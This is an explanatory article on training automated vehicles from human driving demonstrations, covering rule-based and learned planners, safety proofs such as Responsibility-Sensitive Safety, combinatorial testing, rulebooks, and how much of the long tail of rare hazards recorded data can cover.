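# Learning to drive from human demonstrations: the coverage problem and the safety case for imitation

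## How automated vehicles decide, and what learning from drivers means

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. For decades, engineers wrote most of the computer's driving behaviour by hand, as rules. Many now train it on recordings of people driving, because nobody has managed to write a rule for every situation on the road. But recordings don't capture every situation either. Those of everyday traffic contain plenty of lane-keeping and queueing but very few rare hazards, such as a mattress on a motorway. Developers therefore have to consider coverage, which is the share of the situations a vehicle will meet, weighted by how often it meets them, that its data or tests represent well enough to rely on. Before such a vehicle carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, someone also has to make a safety case, which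 is an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for that use.

### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) along a two-way street. A parked van juts into its lane 40 metres ahead, and the car would have to cross the centre line for a few seconds to pass it. A cyclist 70 metres away is coming the other way at 5 metres per second.

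*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical way of handling this, a pipeline in which each stage passes its result to the next. The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Software matches these readings against a stored map to work out where the car is in its lane. Perception then turns the raw readings into a list of what is around the car, here a stationary van, an approaching cyclist and the amount of free road between them. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. In this case, the van stays put, and the car and cyclist will meet beside it in a little over five seconds if neither changes speed. Planning chooses a path and speeds, which here means slowing down and letting the cyclist through before pulling out. Control converts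 the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can inspect what passes between stages and repair one stage without changing the rest. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes its drawbacks. Developers tune each stage to its own target, such as accuracy for detection or safety and comfort for planning, and mistakes accumulate from one stage to the next. For example, a parked van seen from behind looks much like the last van in a queue at a red light. If the prediction stage mistakes the parked van for a queued one, even a planner with no faults will keep the car waiting behind it until someone moves it.

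### The decision as a rule and as a learned policy

In pipelines of this kind the planning stage usually consists of hand-written rules. A compact specimen is the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic simulators use to move cars along a lane. It computes acceleration from the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and a desired safety distance. In its standard form:

    acceleration = A × [ 1 − (v/V)⁴ − (d/s)² ]

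Here A is a maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, V its target speed on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle in front, and d the desired gap, which grows with v and with the rate at which the car is closing in. Behind a moving van, the formula makes the car follow smoothly and plausibly. Behind a parked van, it stops the car when the gap reaches the smallest value of d, typically about two metres. The car then stays there, because the bracket equals zero when v = 0 and s = d, and the formula has no term for going round the van.

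So someone must write another rule, such as: if the vehicle ahead has not moved for ten seconds, no traffic light or junction lies just beyond it, and the oncoming lane will be clear for eight seconds, plan a path that leaves at least one metre beside it. A person chose every condition and number in this rule. It is easy to read and test, but it doesn't account for a courier stepping out from the van's rear doors unless someone adds that case.

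A learned planner is a policy, a function that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does next. It has no written rules for specific things such as vans. In current systems, the policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers use demonstrations to help set. A demonstration is a recording of what a driver observed and did. The observations include camera images, speed and route, and the actions are recorded as steering and pedal movements or as the path the car then took. Imitation learning is any method that trains a policy from demonstrations. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the driver's action from the observation.

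Write o for an observation, a for the action the driver took, D for the collection of recordings, π for the policy and θ for the network's adjustable values. Behaviour cloning then looks for the θ that achieves

    minimum of  E[ ℓ( π(o; θ), a ) ],   with (o, a) drawn from D

The symbol ℓ stands for a loss, a number that grows as the policy's action departs from the driver's, and E stands for its expected value, in practice the average over the recordings. If the driver turned the wheel 10 degrees to get round the van and the network's output is 4 degrees, a squared-error loss is 36, and the training procedure shifts θ slightly so that the output moves towards 10. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The expression has no term for vans, cyclists or collisions. The average covers only observations that drivers recorded, so the objective does not constrain the policy's behaviour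 anywhere else, and that behaviour is a by-product of what the network learned from the recordings.

The "action" can be either a driving command or a series of waypoints. Early systems produced steering and pedal commands directly, because those were easy to collect. Chen and colleagues point out that predicting commands moment by moment can make the driving jerky, and that a network trained on commands specialises in the handling of one vehicle. Other systems predict waypoints, which are positions for the next few seconds, and a separate controller follows them. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between the two approaches.

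Behaviour cloning is attractive because nobody has to define good driving. Other imitation methods try to infer a definition from what drivers do. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, estimates the reward function, a numerical score of how good a driving outcome is, that would explain the drivers' behaviour. Commercial systems seldom rely on cloning alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach in which developers use cloning to train a competent baseline, then adjust it with a second round of training on rare cases, using explicit rewards.

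A system that learns from drivers can still misjudge a parked vehicle. In September 2026 the ride-hailing company Uber began offering rides in London in cars driven by software from Wayve, a British developer whose system learns from experience instead of following rigidly programmed responses. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which relays a report in the magazine Autocar, describes one of these cars stopping in Whitehall behind a car parked in the middle of the road. It had apparently taken the parked car for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer round it. This is one passenger's anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. An engineer could look up which condition had failed in a rule-based planner, but a learned policy may have no explicit condition to check.

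### Open loop and closed loop

A developer can test a policy against a recording or let it drive, and the two tests may give different results. In open-loop evaluation, the tester replays a fixed recording, such as the approach to the van, and measures how far the network's proposed path at each moment lies from the path the human took. This needs no simulator and uses real traffic and sensor data. But the proposed path does not affect what happens next, because the recording continues from where the human was. A policy that steers a few centimetres too close to the kerb at every step can score very well, because the recording returns it to the middle of the lane each time.

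Open-loop scores also penalize harmless differences from the recorded driver. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a turning lane. Merging immediately and merging a little later may both be fine, but the score is lower for whichever option the recorded driver did not choose.

In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions change what happens next. If the car creeps out past the van, its cameras show a different scene, the cyclist may brake or swerve, and the next decision starts from there. Driving on a real road is closed-loop. To simulate it, developers need other road users who react, sensor images from places the recording car never went, and believable vehicle physics. Even then, good results in simulation may not carry over to the road. Chen and colleagues still recommend realistic closed-loop tests wherever they are available, and conclude that open-loop results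 are not conclusive evidence of better closed-loop driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from offline metrics to closed-loop benchmarks such as CARLA and nuPlan, two widely used simulation environments.

### What "end-to-end" describes

An end-to-end system can also be modular, although press coverage often contrasts the two. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and produces a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that the training procedure can calculate how a small change to any value inside the program would alter the final error. It can therefore use the error in a bad path past the van to correct both the part that plans and the part that detects objects in one operation. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's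 self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture, and "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, is the clearest example. Its network has three parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text together for slower reasoning about unusual scenes. Waymo trained the vision-language model using Google's Gemini. The third part, the world decoder, takes the results of both. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists both driving actions and predictions of other road users among the decoder's outputs, so the classical stages of prediction and planning have merged. In the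 van example, the encoder would locate the van and cyclist accurately, while the vision-language model would be more likely to make sense of the hazard lights and the courier with a trolley. Training uses errors in the decoder's output to adjust the other two parts.

Waymo keeps the parts separate for speed, geometric accuracy and testing. Its engineers know what the encoder is for, so they can check directly whether it found every object in a scene, which is hard to do in a single model. Tesla and Wayve argue that simpler designs work better once they have enough data and computing power. Understanding AI suggests that both camps exaggerate the gap, and notes that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly single model includes a "safety expert sub-system". That seems right. Readers can infer a good deal about how a system learned from the label "end-to-end", but little about whether anyone can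 inspect it.

### Supervised and driverless operation

How much a policy's mistakes matter depends on whether a person is there to catch them. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation in levels from 0 to 5, and most of the argument about learned driving concerns two of them. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, even though, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the car may complete an entire trip without the driver touching anything. They note that such systems are informally called "L2++". Infobae's *Nvidia desarrollará autos sin conductor de nivel 4 con Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that drives with no human intervention within defined conditions.

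Level 2 and Level 4 systems need different safety evidence. A Level 2 safety claim covers the software and an attentive human together, so much of the safety case must address whether people stay attentive when they rarely have to intervene. A Level 4 claim covers the system alone. Miles driven under supervision cannot simply be counted as evidence for Level 4, because the record includes the supervisor's rescues. The Whitehall car delayed its passenger by about a minute, but with nobody in the driver's seat it would have stood in the road until the software or a remote operator found a way out.

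The name of a service or system does not reliably show whether a human is supervising the driving. Wayve (2026) described the London service as both the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing and "supervised" in the same release. Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, reported that drivers remain on board. In Europe, Tesla sells its supervised system under a more accurate name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

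The "defined conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a developer designed a system to drive. Its most visible part is the service map. Waymo's Los Angeles area covered 210 square miles until 3 November 2026, when the company added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The service still did not include rides to or from the city's main airport. In Austin, Nebot and Berrio Perez write, Waymo began inside a fixed boundary and widened it as operating data confirmed that the system coped with local traffic. A narrow domain reduces the coverage problem, since a car that never drives on snow needs no demonstrations of snow. Some of the problem remains, because the boundary excludes road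 types and weather far more reliably than strange events.

### Who uses what at the end of 2026

Waymo is furthest along in driverless service, with robotaxis in 15 US cities and, by August, more than 200 million autonomous miles. A network trained end to end does the driving, and a separate onboard layer checks its output. Gravell, in *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of the company's account, presumes that this layer is not learned. Tesla has both supervised and driverless systems. Italy provisionally approved the supervised system on 20 November, becoming the twelfth EU country to allow it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 12 December. Tesla claims that its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million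 autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that includes supervised miles. Tesla relies on learning more completely than Waymo does, at least by Nebot and Berrio Perez's rather admiring account, in which one network replaced the hand-written code from camera to steering. Wayve also builds its system around a single learned model, and its 15 London cars still have safety drivers. Nvidia runs no taxis but sells carmakers a computing and sensor platform, Hyperion, and driving software, Alpamayo. Mercedes-Benz plans to use Alpamayo for driver assistance in cities, with Nvidia's Halos as a parallel safety layer. The two companies are also aiming for Level 4, without a launch date. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, found in October that none of the European projects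 built on Hyperion was yet a full commercial service.

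## Why developers stopped trying to write a rule for every situation

The rule for passing a parked van in the previous section had three conditions, and it still did not account for a courier stepping out from the rear doors. An engineer can add the courier. But the right response to the courier changes at dusk, or on ice, or when a cyclist is coming the other way, and each change may need a further rule. The main argument for learning from drivers generalises this experience. It has five premises:

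1. A driving situation is a combination of factors, such as the light, the road surface and what the people nearby are doing.
2. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations.
3. The right action depends on the combination, and not on each factor separately.
4. Engineers cannot write a rule for every combination and make all the rules agree.
5. A policy trained on examples can act well in combinations that none of the examples contained.

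If all five hold, developers do better to train driving behaviour than to write it.

The multiplication is easy to check. Suppose an engineer describes the street with the van by fifteen factors: road layout, surface, light, weather, the car's own speed, the kind of obstruction, its distance, its hazard lights, the width left beside it, the kind of oncoming road user, their distance, their speed, people on foot, the centre-line markings and the traffic behind. Give each factor five possible values. Weather, for example, might be dry, drizzle, heavy rain, fog or snow. The number of combinations is

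    5^15 = 30,517,578,125

or about 30 billion. An engineer who wrote one rule a minute, day and night, would need some 58,000 years, and a sixteenth factor would make that 290,000. Some combinations are impossible, since an empty oncoming lane has no oncoming speed. But even if 99% of them were impossible, 305 million would remain.

### A rule that holds in endless situations

The count is correct, but developers don't write a separate rule for each combination. A speed limit, for example, applies in both fog and sunshine. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took this idea much further for the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty of care mathematically by formalising five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly,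 do not take right of way that you have not been given, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. For two cars travelling in the same direction, it is

    d_min = max{ 0,  vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B) }

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. A is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds, b the least it will then brake, and B the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming the worst case, that it accelerates at A throughout. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking to a stop.

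For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which respects this gap never hits the car in front. The proof starts at a moment when the gap is safe. No collision can happen until the gap has shrunk below d_min. From that point the rear car may accelerate at no more than A for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes d_min large enough for this response to end without contact. The car is then back in a safe position, so the same reasoning applies to each later stretch of the trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a mathematical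 argument.

Not every combination needs its own rule. The formula has no term for the time of day, the road layout or the kind of vehicle in front, so one line of algebra covers all 30 billion combinations on the engineer's grid.

However, the rule covers them only for the question of how close the car may get. With the same illustrative values, a car approaching the parked van at 8 metres per second needs a gap of about 12 metres. The rule will keep it from hitting the van, but the planner has to decide whether to wait, pull out at once or let the cyclist through first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left RSS independent of the planner's design.

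The proof also assumes that the front car will brake no harder than B. If it brakes harder, the rear car may hit it. A developer can guard against this by raising B, but that lengthens the gap the rear car must keep. In the example above, an unlimited B would increase the gap from 29 metres to 54, because the car would have to treat everything ahead of it as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values. They also accept that the values should differ on wet roads, ice and snow. An engineer therefore no longer needs a separate rule for ice, but still needs a separate value for it and a way for the car to recognise it.

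### Few-factor faults in software

Software testers have faced the same multiplication of cases for decades and cannot try every combination of inputs either. Their answer suggests a different objection to the argument, which is that most combinations may not matter.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined records of software failures to find how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. Among 109 recalled medical devices with detailed enough reports, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The 329 error reports from a large NASA data system fitted the same pattern. In 2024, slides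 by Kuhn for the US standards agency reported that nobody had yet seen a failure involving more than six variables. The evidence came from databases, servers and network security software, among other systems (NIST, 2024).

Fifteen factors form 105 pairs, and each pair can take 25 combinations of values, so there are only 2,625 pairs of values to test. Each test sets all fifteen factors and so covers 105 of them. If no test repeated a pair of values, 25 tests would be enough. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that real test sets need perhaps two or three times that many.

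| Factors combined | Groups of factors | Combinations of values | Fewest conceivable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105 | 2,625 | 25 |
| 3 | 455 | 56,875 | 125 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 853,125 | 625 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 78,203,125 | 15,625 |
| 15 | 1 | 30,517,578,125 | 30,517,578,125 |

Some tens of thousands of well-chosen tests could replace 30 billion if driving failures also involved no more than six factors, but there is reason to doubt that they do. Kuhn and colleagues limit their result to software whose variables each have a small set of separate values and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. Driving meets neither condition. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a tester has to group them into classes and assume that the car behaves the same way throughout each class. What a cyclist does next also depends on what the car did two seconds ago. Kuhn and colleagues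 warn that the method may work less well for real-time software.

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test on driving functions in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. They ran two prototype automatic emergency-braking systems through simulated encounters with vehicles and pedestrians, and sorted the resulting crashes into five types. A set of 978 tests covered every pair of values, and a set of 21,418 covered every group of three. For one prototype, the pair tests produced four types of crash but never a collision with the vehicle in front. The larger set produced that crash twice. Since the pair tests had covered every combination of two values, the crash must have required at least three. It may have required more, because a test aimed at groups of three also contains many larger groups by chance. Klück and colleagues note that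 nobody has established an upper limit on this number for automated driving.

A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 gives some idea of what such a limit would have to allow for. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes the crash as a coincidence of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Four is within the range Kuhn found, but testing only pairs of factors could easily have missed this combination. NIST recommends testing combinations of five to seven factors, but calls testing systems that include neural networks an unsolved problem.

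Research on learned driving has not settled the matter. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) applied pairs of changes to the input images of two steering networks. The changed images usually activated more of each network's units than images from a rival method, but the researchers did not count steering errors, and NIST doubts whether the number of activated units has much to do with safety. Kuhn's slides show that heavily tested or widely used software has fewer single-factor failures left, and the same would presumably happen to a driving system as its developers fix the simple errors first.

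Few-factor testing is still useful. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used it in *ComOpT* to test Apollo 6, an openly available driving software package, and found among other things that the software sometimes could not make a simple right turn. But the method finds faults in behaviour that somebody has already specified, rather than supplying that behaviour. If an engineer wrote a rule for each of the 2,625 pairs, 105 rules would apply at once, because every situation on the road contains 105 pairs, and those rules would have to agree.

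### When rules disagree

Rules conflict in ordinary driving. "Do not cross the centre line" and "leave at least a metre beside a stopped vehicle" are both sensible, but a car behind a parked van cannot obey both and still get past. The designers of RSS avoided conflicts by choosing their rules carefully. In its simplest form, every other car only sets an upper limit on the RSS car's acceleration, so the RSS car can work out each limit separately and obey the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding one rule could break this. If a car also had to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

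Engineers usually rank the rules they cannot choose so freely, including traffic law. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this kind, developed at the automated-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might score the time spent above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to speed to escape a worse danger still speeds as briefly as it can. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. A rule against collisions ranks above a rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses the line to avoid a crash.

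Censi and colleagues tried this on a situation much like the parked van. Their planner had to pass a stationary vehicle under two rules, one for clearance and one for staying in lane. It crossed the lane boundary and left a comfortable gap when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in lane and passed too close when lane keeping did. Each path follows correctly from its ranking, and the choice of ranking can't be derived from the mathematics.

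The choice can matter much more than that. In another experiment, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Censi and colleagues conclude that such priorities should be set by public regulation, not by engineers.

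Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules for driverless operation in a limited area. They estimated that the full driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would require about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals", arranged in about a dozen priority groups. Although this was a forecast by people who believed in the method, it weakens the simple argument that a complete rulebook would have too many combinations of rules to manage. Two hundred rules can conflict in 19,900 pairs, but a ranking settles most of those conflicts without anyone having to consider each pair. The number of rules alone therefore does not look like a large obstacle.

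Trade-offs are the greater difficulty. In a strict ranking, the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If clearance ranks above lane keeping and the target is one metre, the car will cross the line to increase its gap from 99 centimetres to 100, which few drivers would do. Engineers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and adding their weighted scores, but then someone has to choose the weight, and in another of nuTonomy's experiments changing the weight changed the path. The best weight on an empty suburban street is unlikely to be the best one beside a school, so engineers would again have to account for combinations of circumstances, this time when choosing the weights.

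Censi and colleagues recognised this problem. Theirs is a leading proposal for organising written rules, and it keeps hand-written safety rules at the top of the ranking. But they suggest learning finer judgements, such as the minimum clearance, from recorded data so that the car adapts to local driving habits.

### What the developers say

Companies that have switched from written rules to learning give similar reasons. They all sell the resulting systems or want investment in them, so their statements are evidence of what they came to believe but only weak evidence that they were right.

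The best-known case is Tesla's. On a test drive that he streamed live in August 2023, Elon Musk said that version 11 of the company's Full Self-Driving software contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, relays his explanation that the new version had no line of code defining a roundabout or instructing it to slow down for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists. Outsiders cannot check the line count, and plenty of reliable software is longer. During the drive, the car handled a roundabout well, rolled through a stop sign, and nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened. Musk also said that Tesla, having removed the stop sign rule from the code, had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

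Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives a reason that fits the trouble with rankings and weights. In a talk quoted by Understanding AI, he said Tesla had liked explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult." In a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he says that self-driving cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time, such as whether to steer round a puddle by using an empty oncoming lane, and that a system trained on human data learns to value what humans value. Drivers do make such judgements without written rules, but a network trained on their driving may learn the values behind those judgements or only the usual manoeuvres. Elluswamy has an obvious interest in saying that it learns the values.

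Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, raised a more basic problem when he told Understanding AI that in driving one cannot "just enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver." He was talking about how software should describe the objects around the car, rather than about rules as such. In older systems, a programmer decided that a vehicle's record would hold its type, its speed and whether its indicator was on. Waymo now lets training determine what to record, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head and arms. His remark applies to the whole argument because every count in this section began with an engineer writing down fifteen factors. If the courier's glance over his shoulder matters and no factor records it, engineers cannot write a rule about it or vary it in a test set, however many combinations the rules or tests cover. Dolgov's view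 deserves a little more weight than the others because Waymo still defends coded rules for other purposes.

Wayve objects to written rules even as a safety measure. Its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, said in a July 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when something unpredictable happens. People, he said, stay safe by becoming cautious when they don't know what will happen next. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", and it uses coded rules and maps alongside its own models. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expected learned systems to be faster to develop and deploy but would not call either approach safer.

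Badrinarayanan is right that a rule written for expected cases may fail outside them, but the RSS minimum gap applies equally to any vehicle, however unusual, as long as the car can measure its distance and speed. Rules seem to work well when a decision depends on one simple quantity, and badly when a driver would weigh several things at once.

### From examples to unseen combinations

The remaining premise is that a policy trained on examples can handle combinations it has not seen. Developers need this premise most, because recording 30 billion distinct situations with a fleet is as unrealistic as writing a rule for each one.

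A policy could learn from a few thousand well-spread examples to choose the right speed past the van in billions of situations that appear nowhere in its data. This would be possible if the speed depended on the fifteen factors only individually and in pairs. For example, wet roads and darkness would each lower the speed, and their combination would take off a little extra. The speed for every combination of factors would then follow from 1,741 numbers: one starting value, 60 adjustments for single factors and 1,680 for pairs. The examples could be enough to determine them all. An engineer could write such a formula too, but would have to get the numbers from somewhere, and estimating them from recorded driving is already a simple kind of learning.

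The same calculation shows how the premise could fail. If a group of four factors calls for a different action, like the white truck against the bright sky, and no example contains that group, the policy can't learn the exception from the examples and will do whatever the pairs suggest. A neural network can represent far more complicated patterns than this formula, but outside its recordings, its performance also depends on how closely the world follows the pattern it has learned.

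Developers can at least measure how much of what a vehicle meets is new to it. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a score for this purpose. Let S be the set of all combinations of t factor values in the training data, and U the set of those the vehicle meets in use. The score is

    |U \ S| / |U|

which is the share of the combinations met in use that never occurred in training. A score of 0 means that all of them occurred, and 1 that none did. A policy might score close to 0 on pairs and much worse on groups of four, because the number of possible groups grows so quickly. The score also counts each combination once, whether the vehicle meets it every morning or once in ten years, and it misses any factor that nobody thought to list.

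The case against writing every rule by hand therefore holds up, though for somewhat different reasons than the large number of combinations suggests. A good rule covers endless situations, and a few hundred ranked rules might cover the traffic code. But engineers have failed to write down all the factors that matter and all the trade-offs between them. None of the five premises, however, is about what the recordings contain, and a fleet of cameras faces the same thirty billion combinations as a team of engineers.

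## What recorded human driving covers and what it leaves out

A fleet's recordings contain whatever its drivers happened to meet. To say how much of the road they cover, sort all driving situations into kinds, such as "mattress lying in a motorway lane". Let p be the share of situations that belong to a given kind, and n the number of times the kind appears in the data. The coverage of the data set is then

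    C = sum of p over all kinds with n ≥ m

where m is the number of examples a policy needs before a developer can rely on it in situations of that kind. Because the sum weights each kind by its frequency, a data set full of cruising, queueing and parked vans can have coverage above 99% and still lack most kinds of hazard. Those hazards belong to the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together turn up regularly. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of Waymo slides, gives toddlers on the loose and a barbecue grill falling off a truck as examples.

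If a car drives into the mattress, the cause may be a failure of coverage. The recordings may contain no mattresses (n = 0) or too few to have affected training (0 < n < m). If they contain plenty and the policy still handles mattresses badly, coverage isn't the problem, and the policy may have learned the wrong cue.

A situation can be common on the road and still be missing from the training data. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently not been trained on scenes in rain or near roadworks, where people wear it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in or missing from the training data, however common it is in the world. He also says that any mistake not caused by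 an equipment defect shows, by definition, that the system was under-trained on something, which seems too broad. Koopman warns in the same article that training on examples of a fault sometimes fails to fix it. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects end-to-end training is the cause but says this is not yet known. Collecting more examples may be the wrong remedy for such faults.

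### Estimating what the recordings lack

Nobody can look up p for a kind of situation that no one has recorded. But a developer can estimate the combined share of all such kinds, which statisticians call the unseen probability mass. It is the chance that the next situation will be of a kind the data do not contain. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

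    unseen mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If one observation is removed from the collection, the rest will still contain its kind unless that kind occurred only once. The formula therefore gives the fraction of observations that would have been new to a collection one item smaller, which is a good guess at the chance that the next one will be new. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 hazards and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, about 30% of the hazards it meets next will be unfamiliar.

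Now suppose that there are 100,000 kinds of hazard and that each occurs once in 10 billion miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles, so a billion recorded miles contain about 10,000 hazards, or an average of 0.1 for each kind. The probability that a given kind never appears is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, so the recordings contain about 9.5% of the kinds. The vehicle still meets one of the 90,500 unrecorded kinds about every 110,000 miles, compared with every 100,000 miles if the fleet had recorded nothing.

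About 9,050 kinds appear exactly once in those recordings. The Good-Turing estimate is 9,050 divided by 10,000, or 90.5%, which matches the true value. The developer can calculate it without knowing how many kinds exist.

| Recorded miles | Kinds recorded at least once | Kinds recorded three times or more | Miles between unrecorded kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.5% | 0.015% | 110,000 |
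| 10 billion | 63% | 8% | 272,000 |
| 50 billion | 99.3% | 88% | 14.8 million |
| 100 billion | 99.995% | 99.7% | 2.2 billion |

If a policy needs three examples of a hazard, a billion miles supply enough for only about 15 of the 100,000 kinds.

This example resembles one that Koopman (2018) presented at a NASA workshop, comparing two imaginary worlds. The first has 100 kinds of unsafe surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. In either world, a car meets a surprise every million miles, so a billion miles of testing would produce about 1,000. In the first world, testers would see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, they would see 1% of the kinds, and fixing those would extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Testers could tell the worlds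 apart by counting the kinds seen only once, which would number close to zero in the first and about 990 in the second. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that any simple process of driving, failing and fixing could fail in a world like the second.

The Good-Turing estimate allows for some hazards being rarer than others, as real ones are, but it assumes that hazards occur independently. If forty cars film the same flood, the collection gains forty observations of one event, and the estimate of what is missing comes out too low. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of hazard. Splitting mattresses into wet and dry produces more kinds seen only once and raises the estimate, while classing everything as "object in the road" pushes it towards zero. The estimate also assumes that the world stays the same, which Koopman doubts.

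The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions. It assumes that the recorded miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive, and if they don't, the recordings cover less than the table suggests. It also assumes that a recording of one kind of hazard doesn't help with another, and if it does help, the recordings cover more.

### The curse of rarity

A hazard that appears in the recordings may still have almost no effect on the policy. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them, and that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. They distinguish this problem from the "curse of dimensionality", the mathematician Richard Bellman's name for the way a space of possibilities grows with each added factor, as in the fifteen-factor count.

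The problem arises from the way networks learn. For each example in a batch, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the network's values would reduce the error. It averages the gradients over the batch and takes a small step. In Liu and Feng's model, the gradients from ordinary driving cancel out on average, and only the critical examples push the network consistently towards safer behaviour. The ordinary examples still add noise. If critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, then

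    variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

When one example in a million is critical, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times greater than it would be if the procedure used only critical examples. With a typical batch size of 512, a critical example would appear about once in 1,950 batches.

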